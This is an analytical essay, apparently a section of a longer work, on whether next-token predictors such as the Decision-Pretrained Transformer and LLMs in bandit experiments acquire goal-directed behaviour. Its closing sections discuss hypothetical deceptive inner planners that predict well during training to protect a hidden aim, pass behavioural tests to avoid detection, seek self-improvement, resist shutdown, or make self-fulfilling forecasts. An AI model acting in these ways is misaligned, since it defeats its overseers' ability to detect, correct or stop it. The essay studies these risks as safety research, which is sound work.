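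*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.5 models on 16 kinds of bandit. It scored each method by win-rate, the percentage of comparisons with other methods in which it earned significantly more reward. Given a full list of past results, the models scored from 7.6% for the smallest Gemma to 45.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 90.6% for UCB. Giving them a summary of those results instead raised Pro's score to 60.0% but halved that of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

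The smaller Gemini model, Flash, hardly adapted in the bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. Even with summaries, its share of pulls on the best arm rose only from 9.3% after 100 rounds to 10.7% after 1,000, while UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

Nie and colleagues then trained Flash to predict the actions that UCB had taken. Its win-rate rose from 27.7 to 65.6, higher than any result for the Pro model without this training. The loss was again the negative log-likelihood, with no reward term. Unlike a DPT's labels, these targets include exploratory actions for the model to copy, so the method is closer to Algorithm Distillation. The result is good evidence that Flash could learn to explore through prediction, and that it had explored poorly because its earlier training either lacked suitable targets or hadn't made the skill easy to elicit with an ordinary prompt.

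Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found something similar with Gemma 2. They tested only instruction-tuned versions, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten arms and 50 rounds, and using written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the larger two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models tended to settle on the best of the arms they had tried.

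The smallest model also copied frequent actions. When Schmied and colleagues gave it records that repeated one action, it chose that action up to 96% of the time, even when the reward was low, compared with 14% for the largest model. They suggest that this tendency comes from supervised pretraining, which is plausible because someone who has made the same choice 50 times in a text will probably make it again. A DPT trained on randomly chosen actions would learn that an action's frequency doesn't indicate how good it is.

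The 27-billion-parameter model often failed to follow a good exploration rule even when it had correctly worked out which arm the rule favored. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out UCB, calculate the UCB values and act on them. Its calculations identified the correct arm 87% of the time. In those cases, it took that arm only 21% of the time and chose the best of the arms it had already tried 58% of the time.

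When the program instead made the model try every arm once at the start, the largest model nearly matched UCB. The model could use evidence once it had some, much as Vintix II could perform some robot-arm tasks after seeing demonstrations but could not discover them alone. These tests used temperature 0 by default, so they don't measure how much the models would explore with sampled outputs.

### Improving from scores

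The title of *Reward Is Enough* makes a much more optimistic claim about in-context learning. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave a model the same task, together with all its earlier answers and a numerical score for each. They tested the method on creative writing, simulated science experiments, competition mathematics and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For the Game of 24 they used GPT-4.1, a post-trained model.

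Song and colleagues report that the answers improved as the record grew, and that the method clearly beat two others in which models criticise and revise their own work. Performance fell when they removed the rewards or shortened the record. The drop without rewards is good evidence that the model used them, because making more attempts would not explain it.

It is weaker evidence that exploration came from pretraining. In one version of the method, the prompt alternately told the model to try something different and to build on its highest-scoring answers. In the other, the prompt described both options and let the model choose. The prompt also identified each number as a reward. It therefore supplied much of the goal and the search strategy, as the training labels do for a DPT's goal.

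For creative writing and the Game of 24, the same language model also provided the scores. Its answers can still improve because judging an answer can be easier than producing one, but the scores add no outside information, unlike a bandit payout, which the system could not have worked out itself.

### When the names of the arms matter

Text prediction also gives models expectations about words and numbers, which can interfere with learning from rewards. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was unlikely. GPT-4 had further training after pretraining, which did not remove this effect.

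In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested whether the names of a bandit's arms have a similar effect. They used three instruction-tuned models and three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The arms had random names such as "f4tjo5", names that matched their rewards ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), or the same names with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

The table shows regret in a version without noise, where pulling each arm once reveals which is best. A score of 0 means always choosing the best arm, 1 means always choosing the worst, and random choice would average 0.5. UCB scored 0.15.

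| Model | Random names | Matching names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

With random names, two of the three models did about as well as UCB. This is better than most results from 2024, though the problem is much easier with only three arms and no noise. With swapped names, Qwen and OLMo did worse than random choice because they mostly stayed with the arm called "Highest" without learning the other arms' rewards.

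Gemini was much more robust here, but its regret still rose to 0.56 when the task was to recommend clothes and the names misleadingly suggested which would suit the user. Each result comes from ten runs, so small differences mean little, but the effect of misleading names is far too large to dismiss.

The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made the average rewards negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the differences between the arms stayed the same. They suggest that the models treat rewards as if they fell on a familiar scale, where a first reward of 75 looks like a success and −25 looks like a failure, even if it is the best reward available.

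Relying on prior expectations can be reasonable. A DPT also relies on what it learned about its training tasks, and names are usually informative in ordinary life. The mistake is failing to check those expectations when checking is so easy. An ideal predictor of text might make the same mistake if most people in its training data trusted such names.

### What further training changes

Post-training can change the probabilities that a DPT relies on for exploration. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people tend to prefer. The RLHF models were worse at predicting text from every source tested, including conversations with chat assistants. Extra training on the test sources did not close the gap.

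The RLHF models also made far more confident predictions as they wrote. Their most probable next token (a word or part of a word) had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Across 100 of the RLHF models' responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 on average. Li and colleagues suggest that these repeated passages work like an outline, helping the model write a long, coherent answer.

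They propose that the conflict between predicting and acting may be fundamental. An agent needs to know roughly what it will do next, while a text predictor has to spread probability over what many different people might write. The DPT is a partial counterexample because it acts by predicting, with no separate training to become an agent. Its targets are all optimal actions, so good predictions become more certain as the evidence grows. The conflict is therefore between acting consistently and predicting many different writers, not between acting and prediction in general.

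The loss of variety could also make chat models poor evidence of how base models explore. If post-training puts most of the probability on one arm, sampling will produce little exploration, as it did for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. A base model might try more arms, but it might not learn from the results. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not test bandits.

Reinforcement learning can also increase exploration if the rewards encourage it. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 on bandit rewards, and the share of arms it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for untried arms during training raised that share from about 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, the same kind of training raised its average score from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

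### Does predicting the world help?

Some developers train agents to predict the results of their actions, hoping that better predictions will lead to better choices. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for predictions that matched the next observation in a text-based world. In one control, they replaced the correct observation with one from a different situation, and in another, they set the reward by coin flip.

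The table shows the results for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, when the prompt listed the allowed actions:

| Extra training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

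Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting the world but preserved nearly all the improvement in its actions. Training on correct observations helped slightly with single attempts. But when the prompt left out the list of actions, the model trained on correct observations solved 52.9% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 70.8% for the model trained on mismatched observations and 74.1% for the one trained on random rewards.

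Part of the improvement may come simply from producing valid actions more often. Before the extra training, 63% of the model's steps failed to produce an action the environment could carry out. All three kinds of training reduced this to below 20%. Che and colleagues also found that the trained models compared more options and repeated themselves less. Coin-flip rewards contain no information about household tasks, so training on them presumably made existing abilities easier to use.

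The experiment's main tests cover one fairly small model, and they don't show that prediction is useless for agents. They do separate predicting the best action from predicting the next observation, which are easy to confuse. A model trained to predict the next observation can learn that opening a fridge reveals its contents without having any reason to open it. The DPT's labels include that reason because they mark which action is best.

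### Why deployed agents are weak evidence

Agents deployed in 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4 was in these early bandit tests. But their developers also train them with reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with tools, where success depends on trying something, reading the result and changing course. If such an agent explores well, its skill could come from the pretraining text, the instruction-tuning examples, the rewards, or a combination.

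In experiments with smaller models, training on bandit rewards or on UCB's choices substantially changed how well the models handled bandits. This is a serious problem for the argument, because someone who saw only the finished model could easily credit text prediction with a skill that came from later training.

However, reinforcement learning may also depend on abilities from pretraining. The random rewards in Che and colleagues' experiment could not have taught the model how to perform the tasks, so it already had at least some of the relevant knowledge. But the model had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text prediction. The success of deployed agents doesn't show whether pretraining supplies most of the skill or only what reinforcement learning builds it from.

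Failures are just as hard to interpret. If a chat model gets stuck on one arm, post-training may have made its choices less varied, so the failure doesn't show that the base model would get stuck too.

### A learning signal inside a language model

The closest evidence about text prediction alone comes from a study of a model's internal activity. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 70B could solve simple reinforcement learning problems from the record in its prompt. They then looked for temporal-difference errors, a signal that many reinforcement learning algorithms use. In one common form, the error is

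$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward from action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. If an action was expected to bring 0.5 in total, and it brings 1 and ends the episode, the error is 0.5. An algorithm would then raise its estimate for that action.

Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features closely matched temporal-difference errors. Altering them also changed the model's representations of errors and expected rewards, which is better evidence than a correlation alone. Fang and Rajan, by contrast, found little sign that their small DPT chose its moves by estimating values.

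Meta released Llama 3 70B as both a base model and an instruction-tuned one. Demircan and colleagues describe theirs as trained only to predict the next token, which would make it the base model. If so, predicting text is enough to produce some of the mechanisms for learning from reward. But estimating how good an action is does not require exploring, since a greedy algorithm can do it well and still keep choosing a bad arm.

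### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would start with a base model whose training data is public, so that experimenters could search the data for bandit records and conversations with AI assistants. OLMo would be a good choice, because its developers publish the data and Li and colleagues have already compared its base and post-trained versions. The experimenters would run both versions on the same bandits and read the probability each version assigns to each arm directly from its output.

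The prompt would have to suit a base model, which continues documents and may not follow instructions. It could be a log of button presses and payouts, with random names for the buttons and no advice about exploring. A heading would need to state the player's goal, since a plain log gives no reason to predict high payouts. The goal could be to find the highest-paying button in half of the logs and the lowest-paying button in the other half. A model that adapted to the stated goal would look for different buttons in the two cases, just as DPTs trained on best-arm and worst-arm labels would.

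The program should sample from the model's probabilities in some runs and choose the most probable button in others. Shuffling the payouts among the buttons would show whether the model was learning from those payouts. Adding a button that reveals the best one but never pays well would test whether the model seeks information. To check for self-delusion, the experimenters could compare the model's responses to identical actions when the log labels them as chosen by an expert and when it labels them as chosen by a random device.

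The test would also need many more runs than the early studies had. If a model gets stuck in 20% of runs, there is an 11% chance of seeing no failures in ten runs. With 100 runs, that chance is practically zero.

None of the studies described here ran this test. The bandit studies that identify their models as chat or instruction-tuned cannot separate the effects of text prediction from those of later training, and Nie and colleagues did not compare base and tuned versions of the same model. Demircan and colleagues studied how a model learns from rewards but did not test whether it explores without being told to. Someone may have run such a test elsewhere. It would not be difficult, since open base models are available and a bandit log is only a few lines of text.

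## What does the result change in arguments about agency in pretrained models?

The DPT refutes the claim that training on prediction alone cannot produce goal-directed behaviour. It also shows how little code it takes to turn a predictor into a system that adapts to the results of its actions. It gives much less support to stronger claims, such as the claim that predictors learn to steer the world towards their own predictions or contain a planner with its own aims.

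### "It only predicts"

The simplest argument against agency in pretrained models is that the training loss measures only how well a model predicts, so predicting is all the model does, and any goals are in the user's mind. This argument affects how people judge these systems. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that if language models only predicted the next token, it would be hard to see how they could pose an existential threat.

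The argument depends on the unstated premise that a system can only pursue what its training objective scored. The DPT is a counterexample. Its loss has no reward term, yet on a new bandit problem the trained model tries the arms, finds a good one and mostly stays with it.

Grzankowski and colleagues reject the argument for a different reason. They hold that an object's function depends on what people developed it to do, which can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer added colours and moulds for children. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers developed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed it to lubricate better. On this view, language models are like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

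This defence doesn't cover base models or the DPT, which have no further training. By the same test, the DPT looks more like WD-40, a predictor that people happen to use for choosing actions. But WD-40 lubricates whatever its makers intended, and the DPT finds good arms, so function in this sense doesn't limit what the DPT can do. One could also argue that acting was the DPT's function from the start, because Lee and colleagues chose labels that would make its predictions useful as actions.

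A second argument from Grzankowski and colleagues applies more directly. They imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers but not about whisking eggs. Similarly, an ideal DPT trained on best-arm labels and one trained on worst-arm labels have the same loss and the same records. "It predicts labels" is true of both, so an explanation of why they settle on different arms has to include whether the labels mark the best arm or the worst.

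A sceptic can still defend the narrower claim that prediction doesn't create goals that were missing from the data. The DPT doesn't refute this, because its labels already came from a policy that maximised reward. The results also don't suggest that every predictor would become goal-directed if someone connected it to a loop. For example, a network that forecasts rain outputs probabilities, which nobody can carry out as actions.

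### Simulators and the agents they simulate

On a second view, agents appear when people run a language model, but the model itself is not one. In *Simulators* (2022), janus compares models such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything animals do, but only the animals have goals. Likewise, the trained network is a "simulator", a rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text are "simulacra". A character can plan and pursue goals, but it may disappear when the scene changes. The network would just as readily continue the story of a character with opposite goals.

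The view includes what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's power. The DPT supports the part about goals, because changing the labels changes what an ideal DPT looks for without changing the loss function. But each DPT has only one goal. No record would make an ideal best-arm DPT look for the worst arm, whereas a new prompt can make a language model simulate a character with different aims. The distinction between the network and the agent it produces is therefore much less useful for a DPT than for a language model.

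janus gives four reasons why the best predictor of ordinary text doesn't behave like a system that maximises a single goal:

- People's actions in the text are rarely optimal for their goals.
- Different passages involve conflicting goals.
- Many words, such as the year in a date, are not a step towards anyone's goal.
- An uncertain predictor spreads its probability over several outputs, while a maximiser would not become more random.

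Decision pretraining removes the first three, because every label is an optimal action and all the labels serve the same goal. The fourth, the randomness that distinguishes a predictor from a maximiser, remains, but it also makes the DPT explore, which helps it find the best arm.

*Simulators* leaves open whether a simulator and a reinforcement learning agent would become the same thing if a reward-maximising agent had produced all the training data. An ideal DPT would still differ from the best possible reward maximiser, because it would never pull the revealing arm, even when enough rounds remained for a reward maximiser to pull it and use the result.

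The answer changes if the labels come from a reward maximiser that has no more information than the network, because an ideal predictor would then copy the maximiser's experiments as well. Whether the two kinds of system converge therefore depends on the expert's information as well as its goal.

### Whom does the DPT imitate?

Andreas makes the simulator view easier to test in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He claims that a language model sometimes infers rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote its context, and that these representations affect what the model writes next.

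A toy experiment illustrates both. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes both sets, even though they contradict each other. Each of 10,000 articles lists ten statements by one author, without naming the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict these articles. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

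Andreas concludes that this network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, although the right internal state makes it act like one. Similar evidence comes from a network trained on real text, 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in that network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing the unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network generated.

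In the basic bandit, the "author" of each training record is a program that picks arms at random frequencies. An ideal DPT uses the record in its context to learn about the arms, and predicts the choice of an expert who doesn't appear in the record. A model that instead inferred the author's intentions and continued in the same way would go on picking arms at random.

That expert doesn't match the DPT's behaviour over a whole run either. Suppose the DPT pulls arms 3, 1, 4 and then 3 again. Each pull matches what some expert would do, but an expert who knows the best arm would name the same arm every time, so the whole sequence has zero probability under any single expert.

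The simulator view can accommodate this result. According to janus, what a model can learn from its data is limited by the underlying rules that all the examples reveal together, not by the best behaviour among them. *Simulators* cites the Decision Transformer, which can perform well after training on random behaviour. By this standard, the DPT is a simulator running a process not demonstrated in its labels.

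But this reply makes the simulator view less reassuring. If models could only reproduce agents from their data, developers could learn what to expect by studying those agents. The DPT's labels contain no exploration, yet the trained model explores. Developers also have to consider what behaviour the labels will produce in a model that knows less than the labellers did.

### Keeping predictors as tools

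Some researchers hope to get useful work from a powerful predictor without making it an agent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes giving the model an observation and having it predict what is likely to follow. For example, given the title of a research report, the model would predict the text that people would have written under it.

The choice of observation affects what a model writes. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that this was a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote a text presented as a solution. They note that nobody can tell from this whether the second text was the model's best attempt.

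Their case for the approach has three main premises. First, prediction is a simple objective, which should make it easier to train a model that really has only that objective. Second, a pure predictor makes each prediction as accurate as possible, without trying to make later ones easier. Third, the predictor can provide the benefits of planning by predicting people who plan. They consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get abilities up to the highest level any group of people could reach, but don't expect it to work beyond that.

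The DPT shows how much of this safety depends on not connecting outputs to actions. The same weights that recommend one action from a finished record will, without further training, explore a new task once a short program carries out the actions and returns the results. Choosing not to train a predictor into an agent therefore doesn't ensure that it stays a tool.

A person can also carry out a DPT's choices and feed the results back to it. Suppose an editor uses a DPT to recommend a headline, shows that headline to a reader, records whether the reader clicks, and repeats the process with the updated record. If the editor always follows the recommendation, the editor and the network together behave exactly like the automated system.

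Human control helps if the person is willing to reject the model's recommendations. In the two-door problem, the ideal DPT recommends going left because an informed expert would, even though the model has no information about which door is safe. A person who noticed this could go right instead and avoid the gamble. But the person has to judge independently whether the recommended action is sensible, which gets harder as tasks become more complicated.

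Defenders of the tool approach can reply that the DPT is an unusual predictor, because its training targets are recommendations. A model that predicts camera images would be much harder to turn into an agent. Language models are closer to the DPT, since their outputs include plans and code that people or programs can carry out. The more skilled the person whose work a language model predicts, the closer its outputs come to the optimal-action labels used to train the DPT.

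The people a model predicts may also have information it lacks. In one proposal, Hubinger and colleagues condition a model on a researcher starting a project, then have it predict what an observer would see a year later. If the project depends on an experiment nobody has run, the model has to guess the result, and the rest of the predicted report may treat that guess as a finding. This is similar to self-delusion in a model that treats its own action as an expert's.

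Hubinger and colleagues also warn against feeding a model's research back to it so that it can extend the work. The model might infer that an AI produced the research and start predicting what an AI would write, possibly one with harmful aims. They prefer many predictions that don't build on each other. But the risk still grows with the number of runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of predicting a deceptive AI, 100 runs will produce one such prediction on average.

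### When outputs become inputs

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov doubt that predictors will remain passive. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), they apply active inference, a theory from neuroscience, to language models. According to the theory, living things constantly reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense, either by changing the prediction or by acting on the world. For instance, someone who expects to feel warm but feels cold can revise that expectation or put on a jumper.

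Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model's training to the first of these, because it changes the model's predictions to fit the text. They argue that the model also acts on the world, since people publish its outputs and follow its plans. In 2023 the results mostly didn't return to the model's training. They expected this to change in three ways, each with a tighter loop than the last:

1. Text from one model enters the training data of the next.
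2. Developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously from its outputs and the responses to them.

They predict that as this loop closes, models will become more like agents and learn to change the world to match their predictions.

In an earlier post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), Kulveit gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces the computation that produced it. Kulveit stresses that none of this requires the model to want anything.

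For example, suppose 60% of human writers use explanation A and 40% use explanation B, and a model learns these frequencies. The next training set is half human text and half the model's text. If the program generating that text samples from the model's probabilities, A's share stays at 60% on average. If it always takes the most probable output, all the model's text uses A, and A's share rises to 80%. In the second case, the training data moves towards the model's most likely prediction, although nothing in the loss rewards that.

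The DPT supports part of the active-inference argument, because it explores only once its outputs affect its inputs. However, its weights are frozen before it takes its first action, so training can't reinforce computations for their effects on the world. Kulveit and colleagues regard in-context learning as only a minimal version of the feedback loop between outputs and inputs.

The DPT also adapts in the opposite direction from the one they predict. If arm 3 gives low rewards, the DPT changes its prediction because it can't change the arm's rewards. It also predicts the best action rather than its own observations, so it has no expected observation for its actions to bring about.

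Kulveit and colleagues expect tighter loops to also make a model more aware of itself. They imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and could find their own image by waving a hand. The DPT suggests that a system can adapt to the results of its actions without this ability. An ideal DPT treats a record of its own pulls exactly as it would treat the same record from a program that chose arms at random.

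Two earlier experiments come closer to the loop through training, in which a model's actions change its weights and so its later actions. Wang and colleagues trained their network partly on records of its own actions, but each label depended only on the task, so no action could make a wrong label correct. Douglas and colleagues retrained a model on its own games of noughts and crosses, and it played better. This completed the loop, but the goal of winning came from the prompt. Neither experiment tested whether a model would learn to make the world easier to predict.

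The DPT is therefore not strong evidence against the active-inference argument either. Developers may freeze one model's weights and still use its outputs to train the next. Kulveit's argument also conflicts less with *Simulators* than it seems to. In a comment on Kulveit's post, janus agreed with its translation between the two frameworks and reported combining them. *Simulators* argues that GPT has no incentive to control its prompt because it never generates text during training, and Kulveit expects that condition to change.

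### Predictions that make themselves true

A model with frozen weights can still affect what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model trained on past share prices that forecasts next year's price. If it predicts a fall, people may sell their shares and cause one. The model's own forecasts never affected prices in its training data, so training favored neither accounting for this influence nor ignoring it. They worry that a model that did account for it might choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

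A made-up example shows why accuracy alone would be a dangerous goal. If a model gives a bank a 5% chance of failing, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it gives a 100% chance, everyone withdraws their money and the bank is certain to fail. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an expected loss of 0.20 and the second has a loss of 0, so a model that chose its forecasts to minimise the loss would choose the second and ruin the bank.

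Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking such a model only about the past, or about imagined worlds without powerful AI systems. They are pessimistic about simply conditioning on nobody reading the forecast, because other predictors might still anticipate the forecast and act on it.

A DPT in a bandit is a poor test of self-fulfilling predictions, because predicting that arm 3 is best doesn't make it best. But the DPT's actions can affect how easy its later predictions are, so we can still use it to test a related claim about predictors with aims of their own.

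### A planner inside the predictor

The argument for an inner planner starts from the fact that prediction is hard. Predicting people well involves predicting their plans, and a model with limited computing power has to use it carefully. A network that plans how to use that power may predict better than one that relies on fixed habits, so training could favour it. Its planning might then serve an aim other than accurate prediction, and the network could predict well during training only to keep training from changing that aim.

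Hubinger and colleagues accept the early steps of the argument. They think competent predictors will probably need some internal optimisation to manage their own resources, but consider it relatively unlikely that pretraining a language model would produce a deceptive agent. They also think more than one kind of model could do well in training, including one that simply predicts the data and one that tries to maximise its accuracy over the long run.

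These two would behave differently once their outputs affected their later inputs. The long-run maximiser might accept a worse prediction now to make future predictions easier. *Simulators* lists other behaviours to expect from an agent that valued accurate prediction, such as improving itself and resisting shutdown. janus would find these very surprising in GPT, because its training never evaluates the consequences of its outputs.

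The revealing-arm problem, where one pull of arm 11 identifies the best of the other ten, can distinguish the two kinds of model. Suppose an observer scores each prediction against the true best arm while the model plays. The ideal DPT starts by giving each ordinary arm a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. It then rules out one arm at a time, and its losses over the whole run total 10.2 on average.

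A model optimized to minimize its total loss could give arm 11 half of its probability in the first round. This would raise the first loss to 3.00, because arm 11 is never the correct label. But the program would pull arm 11 half the time, and every later prediction would then be perfect. Even if the model otherwise behaved like the ideal DPT, its average total loss would fall to 6.9.

An ideal DPT therefore doesn't act to make its predictions easier, even when a single pull would do so. This result is a calculation, but the same test would be easy to run on a trained DPT. If a trained DPT often pulled arm 11, it could be seeking either accuracy or reward, and experimenters would need another test to tell which. If it almost never pulled that arm, that would be evidence against both.

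Some people argue that human-level prediction requires agency. Suppose a text contains a scrambled version of a password and asks for the original. A person could run a search or pay the owner to reveal it, and a predictor that could do neither would be worse at this task. Critics reply that a language model has to output the next token immediately, without taking other actions first, and that its loss doesn't reward such actions. The DPT shows that an opportunity to act is not enough either, because an ideal DPT never uses the revealing arm.

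Sceptics also point out that nobody has observed an inner agent that predicts text while having other goals. Language models up to GPT-4 became far more capable without showing clearer signs of one. More recent systems act much more like agents, but developers also trained them on reward, so we can't tell from them what prediction alone would have produced.

This absence of evidence would be more convincing if researchers had a reliable way to detect such an agent. Hubinger and colleagues propose several behavioural tests. In one, users promise to do whatever the model predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next. A bias towards simple experiments would suggest that the model prefers predictions it can make come true, especially if the bias disappeared when users promised to ignore the answer. But they acknowledge that a deceptive model could behave well on any such test to avoid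 detection. Ruling out a deceptive model would require looking inside the network.

The DPT gives no evidence of goals beyond those its training labels supply. This is weak evidence against the inner-planner argument, which is mainly about much larger models and harder problems, because a five-armed bandit requires little planning and a network with about 50,000 weights has little capacity to implement a planner.

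The DPT weakens the common inference from skilled behaviour to internal planning. An ideal DPT explores effectively without comparing the consequences of its actions, and Fang and Rajan's network found new shortcuts apparently without planning them step by step. Defenders of the inference can reply that such methods may stop working on harder problems, where a network might have to plan, and neither result rules that out.

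### Which premises change

The table lists the main premises of these arguments and how the DPT affects them.

| Premise | Effect of the DPT |
|---|---|
| Training on prediction can't produce goal-directed behaviour | Refuted, given suitable labels and a loop that carries out the predictions |
| Prediction doesn't create goals that the data lacks | Left alone, because the labels supplied the goal |
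| The same prediction loss can serve any goal | Strengthened in theory, though nobody has run the full test with worst-arm labels |
| A predictor only reproduces behaviour that someone in its data showed | Weakened, because no labeller explores |
| A predictor stays a tool if nobody trains it to be an agent | Weakened, because the loop needs no further training |
| Feeding results back makes a predictor act more like an agent | Strengthened for learning within the context |
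| A predictor whose outputs enter its training will learn to make its predictions come true | Left alone, because the weights are frozen |
| Skilled, adaptive behaviour requires an inner planner | Weakened for simple tasks |
| Large predictors contain planners with their own aims | Left alone |
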